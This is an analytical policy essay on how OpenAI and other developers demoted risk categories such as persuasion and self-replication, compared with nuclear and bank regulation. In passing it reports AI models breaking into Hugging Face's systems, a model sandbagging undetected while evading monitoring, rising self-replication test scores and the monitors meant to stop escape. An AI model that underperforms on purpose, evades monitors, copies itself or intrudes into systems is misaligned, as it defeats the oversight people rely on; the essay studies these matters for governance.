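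For a model at that level, version 2 also calls for safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting harmfully) before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it judged the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

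The text partly supports both sides. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk from a High cybersecurity model, but does not include that condition in its list of required safeguards. Elsewhere in the framework, the response to long-range autonomy is a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical in a Tracked Category, which fits OpenAI's reading better.

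An appendix lets OpenAI meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. On either reading, OpenAI had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company said it had no definitive way to do so, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

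OpenAI added safeguards for cybersecurity, a Tracked Category, because it could not rule out that the model had High capability. Although it had no definitive test of the same model's long-range autonomy, a Research Category, it concluded that the ability was absent and added no safeguards for it. The substitute tests may have supported that conclusion, but the difference shows how much protection a category can lose when it is demoted, even if it still affects releases.

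The dispute came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that some experts thought the models might have reached a category that should have triggered OpenAI's strictest rules. The incident makes substitute tests a weaker basis for ruling out autonomy, though it does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model.

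By September OpenAI was citing autonomy as a reason for safeguards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra's cybersecurity skills and "ability to act autonomously" meant the framework required protection even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, tightened access to them, and set up monitors that alert staff who can stop the work. It required Astra to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. These measures also address much of the replication risk, because a model that cannot access its own weights cannot copy them, but they do less about a model that has already escaped.

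### The promised research

The research that OpenAI promised for its Research Categories has had uneven results so far.

- **Sandbagging.** OpenAI has published findings on this category, which covers models that deliberately underperform on tests. It reported that Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.
- **Long-range autonomy.** Ten months after the promise, OpenAI still had no definitive test.
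- **Replication.** OpenAI had published results before the demotion. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported a score of 0 percent across 100 trials, although the model completed some of the steps. One task was to load an open-source language model on a rented Microsoft cloud account and make it available to other programs.

The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 are the closest thing to a new threat model for replication. One of OpenAI's examples for the highest tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures." This restores part of the old threshold, but only for models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects. A far less capable model might be able to rent servers and copy itself.

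The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The institute tests for abilities that a model would need to escape human control, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

A model that scores 60 percent on separate tasks may replicate successfully in far fewer than 60 percent of attempts. Suppose replication took four steps, the model had a 60 percent chance of completing each, and a single failure ended the attempt. It would succeed about 13 percent of the time. With a 5 percent chance at each step, it would succeed about six times in a million. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model that can retry would do better than this, but the example shows how higher scores on separate tasks can turn a negligible ability to replicate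 into a real one.

These results give OpenAI a reason to reconsider, but they do not directly address its argument, because it demoted replication for lack of a mature threat model rather than lack of ability. The UK tests also predate Astra. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have made replication a Tracked Category. The framework revision it promised in August would be a natural place to do so.

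### Anthropic's checkpoint and Google DeepMind's omission

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold in its policy with a checkpoint for general autonomy, based on whether a model can do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to closer testing and faster preparation, but does not automatically require the stricter safeguards that the old threshold would have required.

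The checkpoint is easier to measure than replication because software tasks are plentiful and a developer can test a model on them safely. It also gives an earlier warning, since a model would probably need software skills to maintain copies of itself. But a model can reach the checkpoint without anyone learning whether it can replicate. Anthropic kept a separate threshold for models that automate AI research, so, like OpenAI, it gave self-improvement a stronger status than replication.

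Anthropic's version has a clearer trigger than OpenAI's because its checkpoint describes an ability that calls for further work. OpenAI describes the further work but not the ability that would lead it to convert the category. However, Anthropic's trigger leads only to more evaluation and does not commit the company to restoring the old threshold.

Google DeepMind went further by omitting its replication threshold from its 2025 framework, and it does not seem to have explained why. The framework instead covers models that speed up AI research and models that might deceive or evade the people overseeing them.

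Those rules, which remain in the 2026 version, probably cover a model that copies itself to avoid shutdown. They fit less well when a user tells the model to spread, because the model is then obeying its user. OpenAI's definition of replication covers both cases because it applies whether or not the model was instructed to replicate. Google DeepMind therefore moved part of the risk to a related category without stating which part, much as OpenAI did with the fraud tests in its persuasion category.

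### What persuasion lost by comparison

| | Replication at OpenAI | Replication at Anthropic | Replication at Google DeepMind | Persuasion at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status after the change | Research Category | Checkpoint for general autonomy | No threshold of its own | Outside the framework |
| Work promised | Threat models, tests and public summaries where feasible | Closer testing once a model reaches the checkpoint | None specific to replication | Continued study, with no stated output |
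| Review | Periodic, with the results sent to the Safety Advisory Group | When a model reaches the checkpoint | None specific to replication | Only the general review of the framework |
| Way back | Conversion to a Tracked Category, with no stated trigger | Further evaluation, with no promise to restore the threshold | None stated | None stated |

When OpenAI demoted risk categories, it kept commitments that outsiders could use. The Midas Project could argue about GPT-5.3-Codex because long-range autonomy still had a definition and a stated response. If OpenAI released an unusually persuasive model, a watchdog could complain about how people used it, but could not point to any promised test or response in the Preparedness Framework. The EU's Code of Practice now fills part of this gap for its signatories, though perhaps only the regulator will see the results.

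OpenAI could set conditions for reconsidering persuasion without making it a Tracked Category again. It could run the same opinion experiment on each major model and commit to a Safety Advisory Group review if the effect exceeded a published figure or an outside study found a large jump. It could add this rule to the policies that now cover persuasion. A published figure would also avoid the main weakness in its plan for replication, which is that OpenAI has promised to act but has not said when.

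## How nuclear and bank regulators move a risk to a lighter regime

OpenAI published its criteria for tracking a risk on the same day that it removed persuasion from its framework, so nobody outside the company could comment on the criteria before it used them. US nuclear regulators took much longer over a similar decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first proposed letting plant operators control some safety requirements themselves in 1982, and it finished the rule for choosing those requirements in 1995. In 2015, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international bank standards, considered moving one kind of interest rate risk into its strictest regime. It kept the risk in the lighter regime but made that regime stricter.

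### Why the NRC wanted a shorter list

Every license to run a US nuclear power plant includes technical specifications, which the operator cannot change without the NRC's approval. They include limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment and performance that a plant needs to run safely. Under 10 CFR 50.36, an operator that cannot meet one of these conditions must shut down the reactor or take a remedial step that the specifications permit.

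The NRC wrote in the Federal Register (1995) that since 1969 the specifications had come to include almost every requirement it imposed on operating reactors, whether or not the requirement came from a plant's safety analysis. Applications to amend licenses had increased several-fold. The NRC believed that this growth distracted its own staff and the operators from the most important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety." It also expected better specifications to force fewer unnecessary changes in a reactor's operation, which carry some risk.

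The 1982 proposal would have divided the specifications into two groups and let operators make most changes to the less important group without prior approval. The NRC shelved it, partly because it had trouble defining criteria for the division. An agency task group and an industry committee then studied the problem, and in 1987 the NRC published three criteria for comment. Groups of plant owners applied the criteria to the standard specifications for their reactor designs. NRC staff reviewed the results and concluded that "a significant reduction" in the number of limiting conditions was possible. In July 1993 the NRC issued a final policy statement that added a fourth criterion, and two years later it wrote all four into 10 CFR 50.36.

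### Four criteria and one instrument

A limiting condition must stay in a nuclear license if it meets any one of the four criteria, whereas a risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to stay in its framework. Doubt about whether a single criterion is met is therefore an argument for keeping a limiting condition in the license, but for dropping a risk from OpenAI's framework.

One item that can be removed from the license is the loose-parts monitor, a set of sensors that detect stray pieces of metal in a reactor's cooling system by sound.

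| What must stay in the license | Does a loose-parts monitor qualify? |
|---|---|
| Instruments that detect a significant abnormal weakening of the barrier holding the reactor's cooling water, and show it in the control room | No. It may give early warning of a leak, but it does not detect the leak |
| Starting conditions that the plant's accident analysis assumes, such as a pressure limit | No. The monitor does not set or control any such condition |
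| Equipment on the main path for limiting an accident | No. It does not start or run any safety system |
| Equipment that experience or risk calculations have shown to be significant to public health and safety | Usually not, but this depends on the plant's own risk study |

The NRC settled the first answer in its 1993 policy statement (enclosed with an NRC letter, Grimes 1994), which lists loose-parts monitors and earthquake sensors among the instruments that do not count as leak detectors. The next two answers follow from how the device works.

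The fourth and last criterion caused the most argument. Illinois's nuclear safety department had asked for a fourth criterion, and the NRC added a different one from the one Illinois proposed. The NRC named four systems that met it, including one that removes leftover heat from a reactor after shutdown. Seven commenters had opposed using risk calculations to decide what belongs in the specifications. In June 1993 the agency's expert committee asked for more guidance on what "significant" meant. When the NRC later proposed to turn the criteria into a rule, an industry representative asked it to wait until both sides agreed on how to apply the fourth criterion. The NRC went ahead and promised to refine the term as it gained experience.

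The NRC thus adopted a criterion nearly as loose as some of OpenAI's. But if an item met one of the other three criteria, an operator could not remove it just because a calculation showed that the risk was low. The engineering analysis also had to support the removal.

### The monitor's route out of the license

An operator that wants to remove the requirement for a loose-parts monitor from its license must apply for an amendment and include its reasons, a safety evaluation and a statement that supervisors from several disciplines have reviewed the change. The NRC also expects the operator to check available risk studies to make sure that the requirement is not of prime importance in preventing or limiting the most likely serious accidents.

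The operator must also identify where the requirement will go and which controls will apply there. Many items go to the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyzes possible accidents. Others go to the security plan or the quality assurance plan, which have their own rules. If an item fits none of these, NRC staff decide whether it needs a new enforceable control. The public can take part before the NRC decides on the amendment.

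If the NRC agrees, the monitor stays in the plant, and the operator must still run the plant as the safety analysis report describes. But the license no longer prescribes a response when the monitor breaks. In the policy statement, the NRC requires compliance with technical specifications but only "expects" operators to keep the commitments in documents they control.

A few years later, the operator decides to remove the monitor. It now has to follow 10 CFR 50.59, the federal rule titled *Changes, tests, and experiments*, which contains eight tests. The operator needs a license amendment if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or would create the possibility of a new type of accident. Loose metal can damage equipment, so to avoid an amendment the operator would have to explain why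 losing the warning would not make a malfunction appreciably more likely.

If the change passes all eight tests, the operator can make it without asking the NRC first. The operator must write down its reasoning, keep the record until the license ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. NRC inspectors can examine the evaluation and take enforcement action if the operator got it wrong. OpenAI has no such duty to record and report its reasoning when it changes the policies that now cover persuasion.

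### Objections to the nuclear procedure

Grimes was answering a Philadelphia resident who worried that companies could now change relocated operating limits without giving the public a chance to intervene. Grimes replied that 10 CFR 50.59 would identify the changes that needed approval, and that the NRC welcomed comments on its public notices. The reply was accurate but did not answer the objection, because a change that passes the rule's tests needs no license amendment and gives the public nothing to contest.

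A commenter on the 1995 rule made the same complaint and added that relocation might weaken enforcement and operators' attention to safety. The NRC answered that the public could take part when an item moved and that its enforcement powers would not change. It also acknowledged wanting fewer license amendments, which means fewer chances for the public to object later.

The same commenter ridiculed the claim that long specifications had harmed safety, since the industry and its regulator said they could quantify the risks of nuclear power. The commenter wrote, "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The NRC conceded that it could not measure the effect but saw no reason to wait. This is a weakness in its case because, like OpenAI, it justified moving things out by the benefit of concentrating on what remained, and it had no figure for that benefit.

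The rule that governed the relocated requirements, 10 CFR 50.59, also had problems. According to the NRC's 2026 proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency wrote the current version because operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. It published that version in the Federal Register in 1999, six years after the policy statement. During those six years, operators were moving requirements into documents that the earlier version controlled.

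In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening the rule as part of a broader licensing overhaul. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described the overhaul as perhaps the agency's most consequential in a generation. Operators could use risk calculations to pass two of the eight tests, but only if the NRC had already accepted the risk model for another purpose and the plant kept its safety margins and layers of protection. They could also change some methods of analysis without approval, under a program the NRC had reviewed. A second proposal in September would cut routine reporting and recordkeeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

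The NRC has a reasonable argument for the July change. Modeling has improved greatly since 1999, and having to seek an amendment can discourage operators from adopting better methods. But the change would also apply to items that left the license decades ago on the assurance that the existing tests would protect them, and nobody would have to reopen the individual decisions to move those items. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning changed in a similar way after persuasion had left the framework, when a help article defined the ban more narrowly. The NRC at least had to publish its proposal, explain it and invite comments.

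The four criteria have lasted better than the rule that covers the relocated items. The NRC's *Technical Specifications* page still presents the 1993 policy statement as the basis for the standard specifications.

### Interest rate risk at banks

A bank that makes long-term, fixed-rate loans funded by short-term deposits loses money if interest rates rise. It must pay depositors more while its old loans earn the same, and those loans are worth less if it needs to sell them. Regulators call this interest rate risk in the banking book. The banking book is the loans, deposits and other positions that a bank intends to hold rather than trade.

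The Basel Committee has two main ways of making banks hold capital against a risk. Under Pillar 1, every bank calculates its minimum capital with a common method. Under Pillar 2, each bank's supervisor reviews the risk and can demand extra capital. Interest rate risk in the banking book was already under Pillar 2, so the Committee was deciding whether to move it up to Pillar 1, whereas OpenAI was removing a category from its stricter regime.

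The Basel Committee's *Interest rate risk in the banking book* (2015) was open for comment from June to September that year. The Committee presented two options, a uniform Pillar 1 requirement and a strengthened Pillar 2. It argued that Pillar 1 would make banks easier to compare, increase confidence in their capital and put them on an equal footing internationally. It wanted banks to have enough capital if rates rose from their exceptionally low levels, and it wanted to stop them from reducing their capital requirements by shifting positions between the trading and banking books.

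Banks objected strongly to Pillar 1. A joint letter described in The Clearing House's *TCH Comments on BCBS Interest Rate Risk in the Banking Book* (2015) supported the Committee's main goal but argued that a single method would misstate the risk at most banks, which would then base business decisions on an inaccurate measure. ISDA (2015), a trade association for the derivatives industry, submitted a response from several associations criticizing the simplifications a standard method would need.

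In *Interest rate risk in the banking book* (2016), the Basel Committee kept this risk under Pillar 2, having largely accepted that it differs too much between banks for one formula to set their capital. OpenAI's defenders similarly argued that persuasion is hard to measure before release. But the Committee still required banks to measure the risk and publish how a common set of interest rate shocks would affect them, and supervisors could make a bank use a standard method of calculation.

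The Committee also lowered the threshold at which a supervisor should treat a bank as an outlier. The test uses the economic value of equity, roughly what a bank's future income and payments are worth today. FSI's *IRRBB* (2017), a guide from an institute that trains bank supervisors, explains how the standard method estimates the fall in that value when interest rates change.

| | Before 2016 | From the 2016 standard |
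|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an outlier | Loss above 20 percent of total capital | Loss above 15 percent of Tier 1 capital |
| Hypothetical bank with $10 billion in total capital, $8 billion of it Tier 1 | Outlier if it would lose more than $2 billion | Outlier if it would lose more than $1.2 billion |
| The same bank, if a shock would cost it $1.5 billion | Not an outlier | Outlier |

Tier 1 capital is the part of a bank's capital that absorbs losses most reliably, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank's supervisor would now have to look at a loss that the old test would have passed. But being an outlier does not automatically raise a bank's capital requirement, whereas a Pillar 1 formula would.

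Critics focused on this discretion. Central Banking's *Basel Committee opts for local discretion on rate risk* reported that the Committee had "backed away" from a common global standard. *Interest-Rate Risk-Based Capital* (2016), a briefing for banks by the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, predicted that most countries would not use their power to require extra capital. Deloitte's *More Pillar 2 On The Way* (2016) presented the outcome as a decision to leave the risk where it was. The Committee was still open to the criticism that it had given in to the banks, but outsiders could compare the two options, the objections and the result.

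The outlier test also depends on the size of the shocks. The Basel Committee's *Recalibration of shocks for interest rate risk in the banking book* later proposed recalculating them, because the originals were based on data from 2000 to 2015. A bank could have passed the test because rates moved less in those years than they did later. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds. Its failure is a reminder that a published threshold does not protect a bank if nobody acts on the warning. It does not prove that the Committee should have chosen Pillar 1, which would have helped only if US regulators had applied it to a bank of that size.

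### What made the decisions checkable

| | Nuclear specifications | Interest rate risk | Persuasion at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Criteria published for comment in 1987, then applied to each limiting condition | Two options published for comment, but no general criteria | Criteria published with the decision; OpenAI did not specify which one persuasion failed |
| Destination | A named document for each item, which the NRC reviews | Supervisors' existing reviews, with a stricter standard | Three policies, with no division of the old category among them |
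| Enforcer | NRC | National bank supervisors | OpenAI |
| Regular reporting | A summary of each change, at least every 24 months | Each bank's results under common shocks | Selected misuse cases and scores for following the Model Spec |

The nuclear procedure is the better model for choosing what to move, because an outsider can apply the four criteria to a loose-parts monitor and judge whether the NRC's answer makes sense. The Basel Committee chose between two treatments for one risk and did not apply a test that could be used on others. Its decision is more useful as a model for what should remain afterward, since banks have to report a number that outsiders can follow from year to year and compare across banks.

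Both cases also depend on an outside regulator, which limits the comparison with OpenAI. The NRC can refuse an amendment until an operator applies the criteria properly, and a bank supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital. The Basel Committee cannot force a country to adopt its standards, but national authorities can enforce them once the country does. Under its voluntary framework, OpenAI writes the criteria, applies them, runs the policies that cover a risk after it leaves the framework, and judges whether those policies work. EU law now gives the European Commission some power over manipulation, but the Commission had no part in OpenAI's April 2025 decision.

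Regulators can also come under pressure to loosen their rules. The NRC drafted its 2026 proposals to carry out the president's executive order to revise its regulations wholesale. Still, a nuclear operator that wants to move a requirement out of its license must convince an outside regulator, while OpenAI did not have to convince anyone outside the company to move persuasion out of its framework.

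## What outside readers can check

Outsiders can judge OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework only from what the company chooses to publish. Research groups rate and compare developers' safety frameworks, but their overall grades do not show which risks a developer has left out or removed.

### SaferAI's score for exclusions

Stelling and colleagues come closest to grading a decision like OpenAI's. In their SaferAI study of twelve frameworks, they scored each criterion from 0 percent (the developer does not mention the subject) to 100 percent. At least two other researchers reviewed every score, and the group published its reasons.

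One criterion is that "exclusions are clearly justified and documented." A developer can meet this criterion by covering all the main risks in the research literature, which for chatbots include manipulation, and dividing loss of control into its parts. Otherwise, it must strongly justify each omission with scientific literature, openly explained threat modeling, or validation by named outside experts. It earns extra credit for listing risks it may track later and what would lead it to add them.

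OpenAI scored 50 percent, the highest of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues praised its explanation for nuclear risk, which they could connect to a threat model. On persuasion, they wanted to know which criteria the risk fails and why. They also thought OpenAI's "measurable" requirement might be too strict, since a risk can exist even without a good test for it. The 50 percent covers all of OpenAI's exclusions, and persuasion alone would presumably have scored lower.

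Anthropic scored 25 percent. The May 2025 version of its policy left out persuasion because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood." Stelling and colleagues thought this was a reason to do more threat modeling, not to dismiss the risk.

The criterion counts for 5 percent of a framework's total score. It carries half the weight of the criteria on known risks, which make up 40 percent of the risk identification score. Risk identification is a quarter of the total. If OpenAI had given no reasons for any exclusion, its total score would have fallen from 33 percent to about 30.5 percent, and it would still have ranked second.

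Google DeepMind's score of 10 percent is puzzling. Stelling and colleagues call the company the only developer that covers all four risk areas they suggest, including harmful manipulation, and they credit it with breaking loss of control down into parts. Under their rubric, that seems to deserve a high score even without an explanation of exclusions.

The criterion also puts more weight on explanation than on scope, so a developer could score well after dropping an important category if it gave detailed reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length, which Stelling and colleagues cite as an example of openness.

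### Other comparisons of scope

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same twelve developers without scoring them. It lists persuasion or manipulation as a covered risk for only two, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. The list shows policies as of December 2025, so readers cannot tell from it that OpenAI once tracked persuasion and that most of the others never did.

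The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine developers letter grades, including one each for their safety frameworks. The table shows those grades beside the other two assessments.

| Developer | Score for justifying exclusions (Stelling and colleagues) | Persuasion or manipulation covered (METR) | Grade for safety framework (Future of Life Institute) |
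|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 percent | No | C+ |
| Anthropic | 25 percent | No | B- |
| G42 | 25 percent | No | Not graded |
| Google DeepMind | 10 percent | Yes | C |
| Meta | 10 percent | No | C- |
| NVIDIA | 10 percent | Yes | Not graded |
| Cohere | 10 percent | No | Not graded |
| xAI | 0 percent | No | D |
| Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver | 0 percent | No | Not graded |

Google DeepMind, which added manipulation to its framework, has a lower grade from the Future of Life Institute than OpenAI, which removed persuasion. The grades depend mostly on other things, so comparing them would not reveal this difference in scope. For example, the institute criticized several frameworks for lacking quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the institute also found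 that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) studies the framework's "affordances," the actions it makes easier or harder for particular people. It classifies a document as requesting, demanding, encouraging, discouraging, refusing or allowing an action. For example, a car that chimes until the driver buckles up requests seat belt use, while a car that will not start without a fastened belt demands it.

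One study compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 types. It found that OpenAI requests some evaluation for three types and some research for three others, and merely allows evaluation of the remaining 18. Two of those 18, "influence at scale" and "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", cover most of the old persuasion category.

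Coggins and colleagues report that OpenAI does not prioritize 21 of 24 types of risk for evaluation. That count makes the framework look narrower than it is for its purpose, because the 24 types include environmental harm, inequality and the welfare of AI systems, which a test before release could hardly measure. They also acknowledge that OpenAI tests for bias, disallowed content and other problems outside the framework. The list of types is more useful for finding where a category went after a developer removed it.

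"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" bases the claim in its title on who holds power at OpenAI. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, controls its resources and can decide without it. When the paper was written, he also helped lead the board committee that was supposed to oversee him. The paper concludes that OpenAI requests safety measures but demands none.

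Yet OpenAI's wording is firm in places. METR quotes the sentence that begins "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until," which most readers would take as a promise. Coggins and colleagues can reply that a promise is no guarantee if whoever made it can set it aside. Their claim is correct in that sense, but it would be equally true of any voluntary company policy, however strict, so it cannot help a reader tell a strong framework from a weak one. OpenAI's delay of Astra also suggests that a rule can influence decisions without being a guarantee.

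The claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities is weaker. It is based on OpenAI dropping the Low and Medium labels, which shows only that OpenAI allows such releases.

Coggins and colleagues' method is more useful for comparing clauses. A reader can mark in a policy what the developer "will" do and what it "may" do. The researchers did this only for the Preparedness Framework, but it would work just as well on the policies that now cover persuasion.

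### Three checks on the announcement

The best evidence of whether a company applied its criteria consistently would be a published table showing whether each category meets each criterion. In April 2025, OpenAI had five criteria and nine candidate categories (three Tracked Categories, five Research Categories and persuasion), so its table would have needed 45 entries. OpenAI named three criteria that self-improvement meets but did not name any that persuasion fails.

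Without a grid, a reader can apply the reason for excluding one category to those that stayed. If it would exclude them too, the developer was probably inconsistent.

A list of criteria is weak evidence of how a developer made its decision, because the developer can write the list after deciding what to remove. Only insiders know whether the criteria came first and what objections colleagues raised. US nuclear regulators removed much of this doubt by publishing their criteria for comment six years before their final policy statement.

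Outside readers can check whether the receiving policy covers each threat listed in the last version of the old category. For each threat, they need to find a clause that covers the same kind of actor doing the same thing. A ban on customers running scams, for instance, does not cover a model that deceives people on its own.

Outside readers can start their search with the policies the developer named. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduces its list of policies that will handle persuasion with the word "including," so the list may be incomplete.

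A broad clause against manipulating people is much more useful if it also commits the developer to some action that outsiders could notice it had failed to take. Without that commitment, the clause is easy to write and seems to cover almost everything. It also matters which document contains the clause. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy California's law and kept its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy. Readers also cannot see the instructions that enforcement staff follow or any exceptions for particular customers, though a regulator could ask for them.

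Outside readers can check whether the developer has set a condition for returning the category to the framework. A good condition would specify the result or event that triggers a review, who must carry it out and how soon. Bank supervisors use a trigger of this sort, the 15 percent threshold for interest rate risk. Promises to keep studying a risk, or to review the whole framework every year, are much weaker, because a developer can keep them without reconsidering the category.

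Even a precise trigger may fail if the developer does the measuring. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A developer could reduce this pressure by letting an outside study trigger the review. Outsiders can tell whether a promised review took place only if the developer publishes the result or a regulator asks for it.

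### Three checks in the following months

Outside readers can check whether system cards still report scores from the same tests, run the same way on successive models. The comparison should start well before the announcement, because OpenAI had already cut its published persuasion tests from four to two by then.

A developer can replace a test of a model's ability to persuade with a test of its conduct, such as its refusal rate, and still appear to cover the risk. A statement that the developer "evaluated" persuasion, with no score or method, is even weaker evidence.

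Readers can also compare system cards with product releases. In February 2026 Google updated a Gemini reasoning mode, which scored more than twice as high on a hard benchmark as the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google initially told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied to the update. Gallagher, who wrote about the exchange, reports that Google later said it had done additional safety evaluations.

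A missing score may mean that the developer has stopped testing or only that it has stopped publishing the results. Employees know which. The AI Office should be able to find out from the Model Reports of developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice.

**Is there enforcement data?** Reports on individual cases show that investigators are working, but a developer can choose to publish only its successes. A regular count of closed accounts is better, but it means little without an estimate of how many accounts the developer missed. Suppose two companies each close 1,000 accounts for running influence operations. If the first company had 1,200 such accounts and the second had 50,000, the first caught 83 percent of them and the second caught 2 percent.

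No company knows how many influence operations use its models, but it can test how well it detects them. It could hire outsiders to open 50 accounts and imitate known operations under controlled conditions, then count how many its monitors find and how long they take. Publishing the result each year would show readers whether detection was getting better or worse, without revealing how the monitors work. The result would apply only to the kinds of operation imitated.

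Much of the rest is visible only to the company, including the accounts it investigated but did not close. When people download a model and run it themselves, the company doesn't have this data either.

**Was the receiving policy later loosened?** Readers can answer this by comparing dated versions word by word. Stelling and colleagues did so for Google DeepMind's framework and found two changes that would not stand out to someone reading only the new version. The company had changed a promise that safety cases "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary," and had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function."

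Old versions of AI companies' policies are easier to find than they used to be. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has recorded 56 policy documents from 12 AI services twice a day since November 11, 2025. It began 13 days after OpenAI changed its usage policies in October 2025, so it did not record that change as it happened. The Midas Project's public dashboard, Watchtower, also tracks policy changes at the major developers.

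A changelog is weak evidence because it may give the date of a change without describing it. A developer can also keep a rule's wording and redefine one of its terms elsewhere, as OpenAI did with "campaigning" in a help article. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for material changes, but only for changes to the framework it publishes under that law.

Testing the models can reveal changes that no document records. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly checked which of more than 400 social issues OpenAI and DeepSeek models refused to discuss, and found that this method could detect policy changes the companies had not announced. For persuasion, a reader could send the same requests for targeted political messages every month and record the refusals.

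Such tests cannot show why a model's behavior changed, since a new round of training may alter refusals without any decision to relax a rule. They also miss changes in enforcement against accounts. If a company told its investigators to ignore small influence operations, its models could still refuse the same requests and its published rules could stay the same.
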